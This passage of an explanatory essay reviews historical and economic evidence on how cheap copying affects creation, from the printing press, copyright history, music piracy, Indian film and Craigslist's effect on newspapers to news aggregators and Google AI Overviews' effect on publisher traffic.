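The models differ mainly in what happens to the creator's reward when AI reuses the work. Koren and colleagues assume that each user who switches to an AI agent takes a reward away from the developer, and in Chan's model publishers lose the visits that pay for their content. In Gans's model, by contrast, contributors earn the same for each answer no matter how many people use AI.

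Changing this assumption can reverse the results. When Koren and colleagues hold the reward constant, in the short run of their model, more people build software and its quality rises. Gans accepts that a large fall in the personal reward could reduce contributions and harm overall quality. The reward might fall because fewer visitors award reputation points, or because contributors dislike giving free material to AI companies. In the invented example above, the contributor would have to lose about $9 of her $10 in reputation before people and AI together covered less than people alone once did. The loss would have to be that large because most of her motive, the $40, does not depend on an audience.

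Even contributors with such motives need a site that stays open. Gans notes that a site funded by advertising might lose too much revenue to cover its fixed costs. His model considers one question at a time and leaves out the site's finances.

The models also differ in what they measure. Koren and colleagues count software packages, Chan looks at costly content on the open web, and Gans counts AI's answers together with people's. All three could be right at once. A programmer might get good answers to more questions than ever while fewer people write answers and fewer developers release the packages she asks about.

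## Unpaid copying: printing, reprinting and the pay of authors

The economic models disagree about how much creators lose when others reuse their work, and the history of printing offers several centuries of evidence. After about 1450 the printing press made copying far cheaper, and publishers in many places could reprint a book without paying its author. If cheap, unpaid copying were enough to end creation, people should have written fewer and fewer books.

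### What critics feared from the press

In 1473 or 1474 a friar named Filippo de Strata, who copied and translated manuscripts near Venice, asked the city's ruler to ban printing. The historian Alexander Lee describes the friar's complaints in *The war against printing*, published by Engelsberg Ideas. Filippo thought the printers, many of them German, had come to put scribes out of work. He also accused them of rushing out books full of errors and corrupting readers with Ovid's love poetry.

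He had a point about the errors. A couple of years earlier, a very inaccurate edition of Ovid had appeared in Bologna. Because it was the first in print, readers prized it and ignored a much better edition that came out in Rome a few months later.

The German abbot Johannes Trithemius wrote a book in praise of scribes in 1492, but Brann (1979), in *A Monastic Dilemma Posed by the Invention of Printing*, calls him one of the press's most vigorous advocates. Trithemius thought copying by hand was better in many respects, and he valued it as the most suitable manual work for monks. He still had the book printed, as Heinzer (2021) points out in *Preaching with the Hands*.

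In these accounts, neither man worried that authors would stop writing. Filippo expected too many books, and bad ones, a concern closer to today's complaints about AI-written books.

### Scribes and the supply of books

Scribes did lose work. The book historian Paul Needham, quoted in History of Information's *From About 1440 -1470 the Production of Manuscript Books Increased*, counted manuscripts dated by their scribes. The number rose from 361 for 1426–30 to 1,035 for 1466–70, then fell to 309 for 1486–90. The fall began just as printing spread. About 350 editions survive from up to 1469, but printers brought out nearly 800 in 1472 and 1473 alone.

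The scribes' trade did not disappear at once. Some collectors preferred manuscripts for their beauty, and the Cretan scribe Zacharias Callierges, who had become a printer, went back to copying when his press failed. Printing was risky, partly because a rival could get a new book's proofs and publish it first. Of about 100 printing houses in Venice before 1490, only ten survived to the end of the century, according to Engelsberg Ideas. Yet Venetian presses had published more than 4,000 editions by then.

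Scribes mostly copied what other people had written, so a fall in their output does not mean that authors wrote less. *Charting the "Rise of the West"* (Buringh and Van Zanden, 2009) estimates how many books Western Europe produced from the sixth century to the eighteenth. Our World in Data reports that, by these estimates, about 3 million books were produced in 1550 alone, more than all the manuscripts produced in the fourteenth century. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* uses the same estimates to calculate that the rate of production doubled about every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years after it.

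Buringh and Van Zanden think lower prices and higher literacy probably explain the growth after 1450. In Florence in 1483, for example, a press charged three times as much as a scribe to reproduce Plato's dialogues, but it made 1,025 copies where the scribe would have made one.

Buringh and Van Zanden count every copy of a manuscript, but for printed books they count titles or editions and multiply by a rough guess at how many copies printers made of each, so both totals are in copies. If each edition had 500 to 1,000 copies, the 3 million books of 1550 would come from only 3,000 to 6,000 editions. A new edition of the Bible also counts as much as a new work. The manuscript totals are uncertain too, because they depend on many corrections for gaps in the surviving evidence.

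The range of subjects is better evidence of new writing. Our World in Data describes research by the economist Jeremiah Dittmar showing that almost all English books in the late 1400s dealt with religion, and that their subjects became much more varied after 1500. Printers could have added some of that variety by publishing old texts, such as the Latin classics, but old texts are a less likely explanation for the later rise of English fiction, between the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries.

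### Reprinting in the German states

England passed a copyright law in 1710, but for more than a century afterwards German publishers could often reprint books from other German states without permission. The lawyer Eckhard Höffner compared the two countries in a 2010 study. He counted more than 14,000 titles in the German states in 1843 and about 1,000 in England, according to Governance Across Borders' *Der Spiegel on the Explosion of Knowledge in 19th Century Germany* (2010). The German states had more people than England, but far fewer than fourteen times as many.

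Höffner credits weak copyright for much of the difference. English publishers used their exclusive rights to sell expensive books to a few wealthy readers. German publishers knew that rivals might reprint anything successful, so they sold cheaply to as many people as possible and constantly needed new titles. Most of these were non-fiction, and the demand for them gave even minor academic authors some bargaining power. The Berlin professor Sigismund Hermbstädt earned more from his *Principles of Leather Tanning* than Mary Shelley did from *Frankenstein*, according to a Der Spiegel article quoted on the law blog IPKat (2010).

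A writer on the IPKat blog wondered how Hermbstädt could have earned so much if anyone could reprint his book for free. A reader suggested that the original publisher had days or weeks to sell copies before a rival could produce an edition. Sales in that time could have covered the author's fee.

However, 1843 is a poor year for testing the effects of weak copyright, because Prussia had passed a copyright act in 1837. In January 1843 the British ambassador there noted that the act covered more kinds of work than English law and protected them for much longer, according to Primary Sources on Copyright. Some publishers had legal protection even earlier, through privileges, which were a ruler's grant to one publisher of the sole right to sell a book in his territory. Privileges were not always secure. A Leipzig publisher obtained a Prussian privilege for the works of the popular author Christian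 Gellert in 1762, but a rival obtained one of his own three years later.

Höffner's estimates for the eighteenth century avoid the problem of the 1837 act. He estimates that about 4 million copies were printed in Germany around 1780, against some 600,000 in England around 1770. But cheap books sell in larger numbers, so the higher German figure could reflect more copies of each work as well as more new works.

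Höffner also finds that new titles and authors' fees declined after German states strengthened protection from 1837. Löhr (2012), in *Die Ökonomie des Urheberrechts*, objects that the drop in titles came in the late 1840s, a time of revolution and heavy censorship, which Höffner does not discuss. Löhr adds that Höffner does not explain the sources for his central comparison of new titles, and overlooks that British professors had less reason to publish than German ones because British universities did not make research a priority until much later in the century.

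In her 2011 review, *E. Höffner*, Dommann is kinder about Höffner's data, which she finds incomplete but openly presented. She still thinks he does not make his causal claim plausible, because he does not work out how much copyright mattered compared with printing technology, censorship and political upheaval.

The German record therefore weakens the claim that authors need strong copyright to produce many books, but it does not show that weak copyright made them write more.

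### Foreign authors in the United States

The United States protected its own citizens' books from 1790 but allowed publishers to reprint foreign works freely until 1891. *Does Copyright Piracy Pay?* (Khan, 2004) studies the effects on American publishers, writers and readers, using copyright registrations, book prices, lawsuits and a large publisher's accounts. Khan concludes that the country benefited from this piracy. She also finds that its choice of copyright rules depended on its level of economic development, so the same policy might not have suited a richer country with more authors of its own.

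American publishers limited competition through a custom called the "courtesy of the trade". The first house to announce an edition of a foreign book, or to buy early proofs from its author, expected the other leading houses not to publish that book. A publisher that ignored the custom risked having rivals undercut its books with cheap editions. Publishers therefore paid some foreign authors, though the law did not require it. The custom resembled the rules Ostrom found among fishing communities. It weakened in the 1870s, when newcomers began selling very cheap reprints.

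Free copying did not always make foreign books cheap. MacGarvie and Moser (2015), in *Copyright and the Profitability of Authorship*, cite Khan's finding that the publisher Ticknor and Fields charged more for pirated European books than for copyrighted American ones between 1832 and 1858. Limited competition may partly explain the higher prices, but the foreign books may also have been in greater demand.

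British authors lost American income but still had copyright at home. Their experience shows that authors could keep writing when one large market paid them little, but not what they would have done if no market had paid them.

### Copyright for Italian composers

The best evidence that pay matters comes from opera. *Copyright and Creativity* (Giorcelli and Moser, 2020) examines 2,598 operas written in eight Italian states between 1770 and 1900. Before copyright, a theatre paid a composer once for a new opera. Other theatres could then bribe a copyist for the score, or hire a minor composer to rebuild the orchestral parts, and perform the opera without paying its composer.

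Napoleon's conquests made it possible to compare Italian states with and without copyright. In 1801, Lombardy and Venetia adopted French copyright law, which protected a work for the composer's life plus ten years. Other Italian states came under French rule after 1804 and received a French legal code that did not include copyright. These states had no copyright law until 1826 at the earliest.

Composers in Lombardy and Venetia could now charge for repeat performances. In 1802, for example, an impresario at La Scala in Milan agreed to pay Giuseppe Mosca 3,500 francs for an opera and another 250 for each repeat that season. The theatre that commissioned an opera also gained, because rivals could no longer copy it freely.

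Lombardy and Venetia produced an average of 1.6 new operas per state each year in the two decades before the copyright law and 4.6 in the two decades after it. Over the same period, the average in the other states rose from 1.4 to 2.1. Using difference-in-differences, Giorcelli and Moser estimate that copyright added 2.2 operas per state each year.

The new operas also stayed in the repertoire longer on average. The number that New York's Metropolitan Opera still performed after 1900 grew about sixfold in the states with copyright and about twofold in the others, though from a very low base.

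Giorcelli and Moser test several other explanations for the increase. Output in the two states rose by 66 per cent even outside Milan and Venice, which were already cultural centres and might have attracted more opera anyway. Composers did not move there from elsewhere in Italy, but more Italian composers came home from France and Austria, and some of their operas may have replaced ones they would have written abroad. Composers other than these returnees also wrote about 92 per cent more, so migration does not explain the whole increase.

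Longer protection had no such effect. Lombardy and Venetia produced 5.59 new operas per state each year under the original law. They produced 5.60 after protection was extended to life plus 30 years in 1840, and 5.1 after it was extended again to life plus 40. These comparisons are less reliable than the one for 1801, but longer terms could be expected to bring little benefit because few operas were performed for long enough. A composer of average age at an opera's premiere could expect about 39 years of protection under the original law, including the ten years after his death. Of 173 especially popular operas, only 27 were still being performed after that long.

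Higher pay can also lead a successful creator to produce less. Giuseppe Verdi wrote fourteen operas in the 1840s and seven in the 1850s, when income from copyright allowed him to stop working like a "galley slave" and spend longer on each opera. Rossini, when he felt underpaid, threatened to give theatres pieces with "nothing new in them but the variations".

This evidence concerns people who lived by selling their work. The operas were not public content, because theatres had to pay to perform them. The study has little bearing on someone who edits Wikipedia for pleasure, but it is a reason to worry about authors who depend on sales.

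### Payments to British novelists

Britain's Statute of Anne (1710) gave publishers 14 years of exclusive rights to a new book, and another 14 if the author was still alive. Booksellers argued that a separate, permanent right existed, until the House of Lords rejected the claim in 1774. An 1814 act extended protection to 28 years or the author's lifetime, whichever was longer.

MacGarvie and Moser collected records of payments for 207 works of fiction published between 1800 and 1829. The median payment, adjusted for inflation, nearly doubled after 1814, from £83.81 to £166.48. A working-class man earned about £24 in 1800, so the earlier sum was about three and a half years' wages. Some of the increase was due to Sir Walter Scott, whose first novel appeared in 1814 and who earned far more than anyone else. Without his books, the median rose by 59 per cent.

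It is hard to know how much of this increase the new law caused. The study compares payments before and after 1814 and has no comparison group of authors unaffected by the law, so a growing taste for novels could account for some of the rise. A 42-year-old writer, about the average age in the data, could expect to live another 29 years at most. If she survived the first 14 years, the old law would already have given her 28 years of protection. The extension helped mainly when an author died early or lived unusually long, which seems a small change to explain such a large rise in pay.

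Two other comparisons in the study give mixed support. Younger authors stood to gain most from lifetime protection, and average lump-sum payments to those under 30 rose fivefold. But this group included only five books before the change and five after it. For authors who took a share of profits without a lump sum, the median payment did not rise. MacGarvie and Moser suggest that these books had less certain prospects, so extra years of protection were worth less. They also mention research on Scottish authors, whose pay rose in the eighteenth century independently of the 1774 ruling.

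Even if the 1814 act raised authors' pay, the study does not measure whether they wrote more as a result. Longer copyright also made books more expensive, according to related research by the same economists.

### Reprinted science books

Copyright can also hold back creation by making existing work expensive to use. During the Second World War, the United States government let American publishers reprint German-owned science books without the owners' permission. The economists Barbara Biasi and Petra Moser studied the effects of the cheaper copies. According to Giorcelli and Moser's summary, they concluded that copyright discourages new science by raising the cost of access to earlier work.

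Biasi and Moser mainly measure how often later publications cited the reprinted books. A citation shows that a scientist used an old book in new work, which is closer to creation than a sale or a library loan. But without the book, the scientist might have written a different paper and cited something else, so citations to the reprinted books can rise without an increase in the total number of new works.

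The study also cannot show whether unpaid reprinting discourages authors. The German scientists had already written their books when American publishers began to copy them, so the lost payments could not have affected their decision to write them. Likewise, an AI company that trains on an old archive cannot affect whether the works in it were written. Unpaid copying could affect creation only by changing what people expect when they decide whether to write something new.

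### Copying works and writing them

The history of printing is strong evidence that creation can continue when copying is cheap and authors receive nothing for many of the copies. Authors kept writing, but most had another source of income. A German professor might have a salary and a fee from the first publisher, and an English novelist could earn money from sales at home. Before 1801, Italian composers received a fee for each new opera, but they wrote fewer operas than composers did once they could charge for repeat performances. Unpaid reuse is therefore most likely to reduce creation where it takes away most of what a creator earns.

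A printing press could only copy, so a printer who wanted something new to sell still had to find an author. Readers of an unauthorised edition could also learn who wrote it and look for the author's next book. AI answers often don't lead readers to any author. With web search, they can also draw on an article soon after it appears, which may leave its publisher a much shorter head start than German publishers had over reprinters.

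The printing press made copying cheaper, but AI makes writing cheaper too, so a machine can now compete with authors at their own task. In the history of printing, only scribes faced that kind of competition, and their output of dated manuscripts fell by 70 per cent in about twenty years. Readers lost little, because a printed Bible contained the same text as a handwritten one. An AI system can replace a writer as completely as the press replaced scribes only if it can produce what the writer would have written, including facts that nobody has yet recorded.

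## Lost revenue and cheaper production: music, film and local newspapers

Unlike the printing press, digital technology made some works cheaper to create as well as to copy. Musicians, Indian film producers and American local newspapers lost revenue to new technology in the late twentieth or early twenty-first century, but production costs fell for only some of them. Most of their work was for sale, so it was not public content, but their responses show what creators do when their income drops.

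### Recorded music after Napster

Napster, a program that appeared in 1999, let people copy songs from one another's computers without paying. American revenue from recorded music had grown through most of the twentieth century. It began to fall in 1999 and by 2016 had dropped by more than half after inflation, according to economist Joel Waldfogel's *How Digitization Has Created a Golden Age of Music* (2017).

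It was hard to prove that file sharing caused the fall. People both buy and copy popular songs more than obscure ones, so sales of a much-copied song can be high even if copying reduces them. Some researchers instead asked individuals what they had bought and copied, and tended to find that copying reduced buying. Waldfogel reports that most scholars in the field now blame unpaid copying for most of the lost revenue.

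Record companies warned that they would have less to invest in new artists. Money can matter to musicians too. Paul McCartney recalled that he and John Lennon used to sit down and say, "Now, let's write a swimming pool." Yet the number of new recordings rose. MusicBrainz, an online database, lists about 50,000 new songs for 1988 and almost 350,000 for 2007. Sources differ on the exact growth, but the research company Nielsen's data also show new releases tripling between 2000 and 2008 (Aguiar and Waldfogel, 2018, *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products*).

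Over the same period, it became much cheaper to make and sell a record. A new artist's album used to cost a million dollars, part of which was spent on getting songs played on the radio. In 1985 record companies spent $60 million on radio promotion, when the industry's profits were $200 million. By the 2010s a musician could make a passable recording with a cheap microphone and a computer, then put the song on iTunes for about $10. Getting noticed was still difficult, but there were more ways to do it. Traditional radio gave wide exposure to about 300 artists a year, while the website Metacritic collected reviews of about 1,000 albums.

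### Measuring the quality of new music

The extra songs might all have been bad. In *Copyright Protection, Technological Change, and the Quality of New Products* (2012), Waldfogel measured quality in three ways that did not involve counting hits. A hit count would have been misleading because people were buying fewer records of every kind, so a song as good as an old hit would sell fewer copies.

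One measure of music quality uses critics' lists, such as a magazine's choice of the best albums of a decade. The critic judges albums from every year at the same time, so a year with more albums on the list was probably a better one. Waldfogel's *Copyright Protection and the Quality of Recorded Music Since Napster* (NBER, 2012) combines 88 rankings from four countries into an index. The index was falling just before Napster and stayed level after 2000.

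The other two measures use airplay and sales by year of release. Radio stations play most songs less as they get older, so a fair comparison has to allow for age. Suppose songs from 1999 received 3 per cent of all airplay at five years old, and songs from 2003 received 4 per cent at the same age. The 2003 songs would appear more useful to radio stations. Waldfogel made this kind of comparison for songs played between 2004 and 2008, and a similar one for albums that sold enough copies to earn a gold or platinum award. Both measures rose after 1999.

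The airplay index covers everything released in a year, so it could rise because there were more songs to choose from, even if the average song got worse. It also tracked post-Napster songs for less than a decade, which is too short to know which will last. The sales index uses awards from about four decades but is less precise.

None of the indices can show how much good music people would have made without file sharing. Napster affected musicians everywhere at about the same time as recording became cheaper, so there is no obvious comparison group. Music might have improved even more if costs had fallen and revenue hadn't. But the evidence does rule out the simplest prediction, that losing half the industry's revenue would bring a visible decline in new music.

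### Why more attempts can produce more good records

Cheaper recording could improve the best music even if most of the additional songs were poor. Aguiar and Waldfogel argue that this is because success is hard to predict. The screenwriter William Goldman summed up Hollywood's ability to pick hits as "nobody knows anything." Only about one new film in ten succeeds commercially, and the figures for books and music are similar.

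Suppose a record company receives 300 demo recordings and can afford to release 100. If it could rank them perfectly, the 200 it rejected would all be worse than any it released. Releasing them all would give listeners more choice but no new favourites. Now suppose the company often guesses wrong. Of the 100 recordings it releases, 10 become hits, but 8 of the 200 it rejects would have become hits too. If costs fall enough for it to release all 300, the share that become hits drops from 10 to 6 per cent, but listeners get 18 hits instead of 10.

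Aguiar and Waldfogel estimated the size of this benefit from sales of digital songs in 2011. They compared two ways of tripling the number of songs available, adding either the songs that had sold worst or those that had looked least promising before release, some of which became popular. Adding the unpromising songs benefited consumers nearly 20 times as much. The ratio depends heavily on how well record companies can predict sales, which outsiders can only estimate.

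The success of independent labels supports this explanation. These labels often released music by artists the major companies had passed over, and their share of top-selling albums rose from about 12 per cent in 2000 to 35 per cent in 2010. Listeners were therefore finding at least some of the good new records.

More attempts help only if they differ from one another. If musicians gave the same AI tool similar requests, another 200 songs might add few hits beyond those in the first 100.

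### Indian films under video and cable piracy

By 2014, economists had looked for a fall in creation after Napster and not found one. Waldfogel joked in the Digitopoly blog post *Piracy Undermining Content Creation* (2014) that the harm from piracy was visible "everywhere except in the evidence about content creation". He and Rahul Telang then found an exception in India.

India makes more films than any other country, on small budgets. Until the 1980s almost all of the industry's income came from Indian cinemas. Then video recorders spread, and by the late 1980s there were about 60,000 video parlours and 30,000 cassette libraries, nearly all of them showing or renting out pirated films. In the 1990s more than 30,000 small cable companies competed for subscribers. Most ran local channels that showed two or three films a day without permission, including films still playing in nearby cinemas.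 Cable piracy was so popular that it took customers from the shops renting out pirated cassettes.

Telang and Waldfogel (2014), in *Piracy and New Product Creation*, examined the box-office income of leading Hindi films from 1960 to 2010, using IMDb user ratings to adjust for each film's appeal. Between 1985 and 2000, films with a given rating earned 31 to 40 per cent below the long-term trend. The paper gives the shortfall as a third to a half because it treats differences in logarithms as percentages.

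The number of films grew steadily from 1960 to a peak in 1985, fell sharply until the late 1990s and rose again after 2000. Official totals include dubbed versions and some regional records are missing, so Telang and Waldfogel used four different counts, all of which showed the same pattern. They estimate that each 10 per cent fall in revenue per film reduced the number of films by roughly 5 to 7 per cent, though their results range from about 1 to 8 per cent depending on the count.

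The average rating of leading films also fell during the period and recovered after 2000, which suggests that producers did not respond by making fewer but better films. Ratings are weaker evidence than the film counts. IMDb did not exist until 1990, so its users rated older films long after release, when the forgettable ones may have attracted fewer voters. The decline in ratings also began in about 1983, slightly before the period that Telang and Waldfogel attribute to piracy.

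India's population and economy grew throughout these years, and film production rose in the United States, Britain and France, so neither a recession nor a worldwide decline in film-making explains the fall. Television is a more plausible alternative explanation, since about 23 million Indian households had a set by 1989 and some people may have stayed at home to watch legal programmes. Telang and Waldfogel could not measure piracy directly, so they cannot fully separate its effect from television's. In either case, the film industry lost revenue and its output fell.

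The recovery after 2000 strengthens the evidence linking revenue to output. The government had tightened enforcement against cable piracy, and new multiplex cinemas charged five or six times as much as the old ones. Producers also earned more from exports and sales to television channels. As their income rose, they made more films.

### Local newspapers after Craigslist

American newspapers lost revenue to Craigslist, a website that began in San Francisco in 1995 and lets people post classified advertisements, the small notices for jobs, flats and used cars, mostly for free. Craigslist copied nothing from the newspapers and carries no news, unlike news aggregators, which show newspaper headlines. In 2000 classified advertisements brought American newspapers about $20 billion, or 40 per cent of their advertising income. Robert Seamans and Feng Zhu estimate that Craigslist saved advertisers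 $5 billion between 2000 and 2007, Seamans writes in *New Research Looks at Craigslist's Damaging Blow to Local Newspapers*.

The effect of Craigslist is hard to isolate because newspapers were also losing readers and other advertising to the internet in these years. *The Impact of Online Competition on Local Newspapers* (Djourelova, Durante and Martin, 2021) uses the site's slow expansion, from 115 places in 2005 to 331 in 2008, to estimate it. With difference-in-differences on more than 1,500 newspapers, the paper compares changes at newspapers after Craigslist arrived with changes over the same period at newspapers in places it had not yet reached.

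This comparison would be misleading if Craigslist had chosen places where newspapers were already failing. It tended to enter large markets with good internet access first. After controlling for those two factors, Djourelova and colleagues found no relation between Craigslist's arrival and the earlier size or circulation of local papers.

They also compared newspapers in similar markets that depended on classified advertisements to different degrees. They classed a paper as more dependent if it had employed a classified advertising manager before Craigslist arrived. If Craigslist caused the damage, these papers should have suffered most.

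After Craigslist arrived, the average local newspaper lost 1.2 of the roughly 21 jobs it had listed in an industry yearbook, or 6 per cent. Papers that depended on classified advertising cut about 14 per cent of their jobs. These papers lost an average of 0.15 political editors each, compared with an average of 0.63 political editors per paper across all papers. Their numbers of sports and entertainment editors showed no clear change.

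Political coverage shrank too, though the size of the fall is less certain than its direction. In the 2021 version of the study, the number of articles mentioning local candidates and members of Congress fell by around 30 per cent at the more dependent papers. *The Surprising Link Between Craigslist, Classified Ads, and Political Polarization* (Butts, 2025) reports that the version published in 2025 gives a smaller average fall of 12 per cent.

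Craigslist had no measurable effect on the number of newspapers or how many pages they printed. A count of all new pages would have missed the loss, because newspapers kept filling their pages while employing fewer staff and reporting less on politics. Circulation per resident still fell by about 4 per cent at the dependent papers. The lost readers were people likely to be interested in news, not those who had bought a paper for its advertisements. Other producers do not seem to have filled the gap. These readers did not turn to other news sources, and *The Great Gutting of US Newspapers* finds that Americans now have less coverage of local government than at any time in the country's modern history.

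The internet lowered newspapers' distribution costs, because putting an article online is cheaper than printing and delivering it. Djourelova and colleagues do not measure reporting costs, but a reporter still had to spend an evening at a council meeting to cover it. Local political coverage was more expensive to produce than sport or entertainment and did not necessarily attract more readers. Classified ads for cars had helped pay for it. When that income fell, editors had a reason to cut expensive work with a small audience first.

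AI could lower the cost of some reporting, for example by transcribing meetings or searching public records. It will save newspapers less on stories that require reporters to meet officials and persuade them to talk.

### Testing whether costs made the difference

Telang and Waldfogel attribute the contrast between music and Indian film to production costs. Music lost revenue but became much cheaper to produce, while piracy in India reduced income without making films cheaper to produce. They have no figures for film budgets in the 1980s, so they assume costs stayed the same. Newspapers fit the pattern if reporting, unlike publishing, did not become much cheaper.

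The cases differ in whether the cost of making a new work fell at least as far as the income its maker could expect from it. In the earlier inequality, this means comparing the fall in the left side with the fall in k. As a rough calculation for music, if revenue halves and the number of releases triples, the average release earns a sixth as much, so costs would have to fall by about 83 per cent to match. An album that once cost $1 million would have to be made for less than about $170,000, which is far more than a musician with a microphone and a computer needs to spend.

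Concert income is a rival explanation, since a musician who sold fewer records might still have made new ones to attract people to live performances. Mortimer, Nosko and Sorensen, in *Supply Responses to Digital Distribution*, find that file sharing reduced album sales but increased concert income for lesser-known artists, perhaps because more people had heard their music, while famous artists gained almost nothing. The result is uncertain because, as the Technology Policy Institute's *Research Roundup* points out, the study contains little data on actual file sharing. If it holds, it would help explain why independent labels did so well.

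Cheaper production can raise output even without income from touring. Film and television are a partial test of this, because their makers don't earn money from concerts. Digital cameras good enough for a professional-looking film came to cost about 1 per cent as much as the film cameras they replaced. American producers made about 1,200 feature films in 2000 and nearly 3,000 in 2010, and the number of new television series a year rose from about 100 in 2000 to more than 250.

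However, neither industry had lost revenue on the scale that music had, so these figures do not show that lower costs alone would have saved music. Indian film does not settle the question either, because both explanations predict that its output would fall. Its producers had neither cheaper production nor a new source of income until about 2000. The safest conclusion is that musicians benefited from both cheaper production and new income, and that an estimate of creators' losses should account for any income they gain elsewhere.

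Hollywood shows that output can also respond very little to revenue. The major studios' income more than quadrupled after inflation between 1980 and 2007, from $9.2 billion to $42.9 billion, as they earned more from exports and from releasing films in other formats after their cinema run. Yet the number of films they released rose only from about 175 a year in the early 1980s to about 205 in the early 2000s. Telang and Waldfogel suggest that cinemas had limited room for more films and that much of the extra money went to stars, some of whom earned $20 million or more per film.

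The same process could work in reverse. If Hollywood's revenue fell, studios might pay stars less and make as many films as before. Indian producers in 1985 probably had less room to cut pay, so they made fewer films. Most people who publish on the open web also have little room to cut pay, because a blogger whose advertising income just covers the cost of a site has no large fee to give up.

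## Finding a source or replacing it: search engines, news aggregators and AI answers

Many bloggers who earn their living from advertising get most of their visitors from search engines. When a search engine starts answering questions itself, it can take away some of those visitors but also bring new ones.

Suppose 100 gardeners search for "why are my tomato leaves curling". When the search engine shows only a list of links, 30 of them open one grower's blog. Then the search engine adds a written answer at the top of the page, with a link to the blog beside it. Fifteen of the 30 learn enough from the answer that they don't open the blog, which is substitution. Another five, who would not have picked the blog from the list, notice its link in the answer and open it, which is discovery. The blog now gets 20 visits instead of 30.

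With a shorter extract, the blog could gain more visitors than it loses. If the search engine showed only the blog's first sentence, nearly all 30 gardeners would still have to click, and the sentence might attract others. But a site's new visitors can come at the expense of other sites. If the five new visitors would otherwise have opened a seed company's page, websites as a group gain nothing from them.

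### News stories that left Google News

Long before AI answers existed, publishers feared that people would read the headlines and extracts on news aggregators such as Google News without opening the articles. Economists could test this when stories disappeared from Google News because of payment disputes.

*Content Aggregation by Platforms* (Chiou and Tucker, 2015) studies a dispute between Google and the Associated Press (AP), a news agency that American newspapers and broadcasters own together. In late December 2009, Google News stopped carrying AP stories for about seven weeks while the two sides negotiated a new contract. Yahoo! News kept its AP stories, so its users serve as a comparison group.

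After AP stories disappeared from Google News, the odds that someone leaving it went to a news site, and not to something like email or YouTube, fell by 28 per cent relative to Yahoo! News. If people had been reading the AP stories instead of visiting newspaper sites, those odds should have risen. Local news sites and national ones with a reputation for quality accounted for the fall. A reader who saw an AP story about Michigan's economy, for example, could follow a link to a Detroit newspaper for more detail.

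The estimate is imprecise. Chance alone would produce a difference this large slightly more than one time in twenty, so the result just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. But sites that carried more AP stories on their front pages lost more visits, as would be expected if the missing stories caused the fall.

A larger test came in December 2014, when Google closed the Spanish edition of Google News because a new law would have made it pay publishers for extracts. *What Do News Aggregators Do?* (Calzada and Gil, 2020) estimates by difference-in-differences that daily visits to Spanish news outlets fell by 8 to 14 per cent. Visits fell proportionally more at outlets with fewer visitors and at those with fewer readers abroad. Advertising revenue appears to have fallen too.

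*The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) reports that Athey, Mobius and Pál studied the same closure and found that news reading fell by roughly 20 per cent. Small publishers again suffered most, probably because readers can go straight to a national newspaper they already know but may find a regional one only through an aggregator.

In October 2014, Google News in Germany stopped showing extracts from publishers that had not agreed to their use. Calzada and Gil found no significant change in visits across all the outlets that refused, but outlets belonging to Axel Springer, one of the country's largest publishers, lost 8 per cent of their visits. In an experiment that Google ran in 2019, links without descriptive text brought news publishers 45 per cent less traffic, according to figures from the British competition regulator that Liu (2026)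 cites in *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay*. Google had an interest in that result, but the independent studies also suggest that short extracts mostly worked as advertisements for the full story.

### Scanned books and Wikipedia boxes

Nagaraj and Reimers, in *Digitization and the Market for Physical Works*, found that scanning library books for Google Books increased sales of printed copies, although letting people search the text could have reduced them. People searching the scans came across old titles they would not otherwise have known about, and small publishers brought out new editions of scanned books. Because these were editions of old works, the study supports the idea that search helps readers discover books, but it doesn't show that anyone wrote more.

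A search company can both send readers to a source and keep them on its own pages, as Google does with Wikipedia. In *The Substantial Interdependence of Wikipedia and Google* (2017), McMahon, Johnson and Hecht secretly removed Wikipedia content from participants' search results. Participants then clicked on Google's results less often, which suggests that Google had become less useful to them. The experiments also confirmed that a large share of Wikipedia's readers came from Google.

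However, the boxes of Wikipedia text above Google's results reduced visits to Wikipedia. A box can replace the article for someone who only wants to know a politician's age, while a news extract seldom tells readers everything they want to know about a story. AI answers are more like the boxes than the extracts, but they can cover far more questions.

### How AI Overviews change what people click

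Google's AI Overviews are summaries that appear on the results page, usually above the ordinary links, and cite some of their sources. Google introduced them for all American users in May 2024. By mid-2026 they appeared on 43 per cent of American searches, up from 15 per cent a year earlier, according to Similarweb, an analytics company whose figures Liu reports.

How often AI Overviews appear depends heavily on what people type. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 popular searches in the spring of 2026. Overviews appeared on 14 per cent of all the searches, but on 65 per cent of those phrased as questions. The gardener's question would therefore be much more likely to bring up an overview than a search for a football team's name would.

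The best evidence on clicks is the browser-extension experiment described earlier. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports that, on searches that triggered an overview, people made an average of 0.61 clicks on ordinary results when the extension hid the overview and 0.38 when it did not, a reduction of about 40 per cent. Overviews came up on about 42 per cent of searches, so websites lost roughly 10 visits for every 100 searches.

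Both groups clicked about equally often on searches that produced no overview, so the extension itself does not seem to have changed how people searched. The top three results lost the most clicks. Links inside the overviews made up for little of this loss, since they received only about 8 per cent of all clicks, according to ProMarket. Liu reports a reduction of about the same size in a second randomised experiment.

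The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, found a similar pattern in a more representative group. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) uses the browsing records of 900 American adults from March 2025. They clicked on a search result in 8 per cent of visits to pages with an overview and 15 per cent of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the overview in only 1 per cent of visits.

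These records cannot prove that overviews caused the difference, because Google shows overviews more often for questions, and questions may lead to fewer clicks even without an overview. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for the length and form of each search. They checked for overviews by repeating the searches in April, so they probably put some searches in the wrong group. This would tend to make the two groups look more alike than they were.

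Google disputes the publishers' account. According to *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026), Google argues that overviews make searching easier and send people to helpful pages, which could increase both the number of searches and the traffic to publishers. Google has also said that the people who click through are more valuable visitors.

The experiment supports neither claim. People with overviews did not search more often than people without them. ProMarket reports that they also spent no longer on the sites they visited and were no less likely to leave immediately. Nor did they find it easier to get information. Google could still be right about the long run, since people may gradually bring new kinds of questions to a search engine that answers them, a change that a two-week experiment is too short to detect.

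### Search visits to Wikipedia

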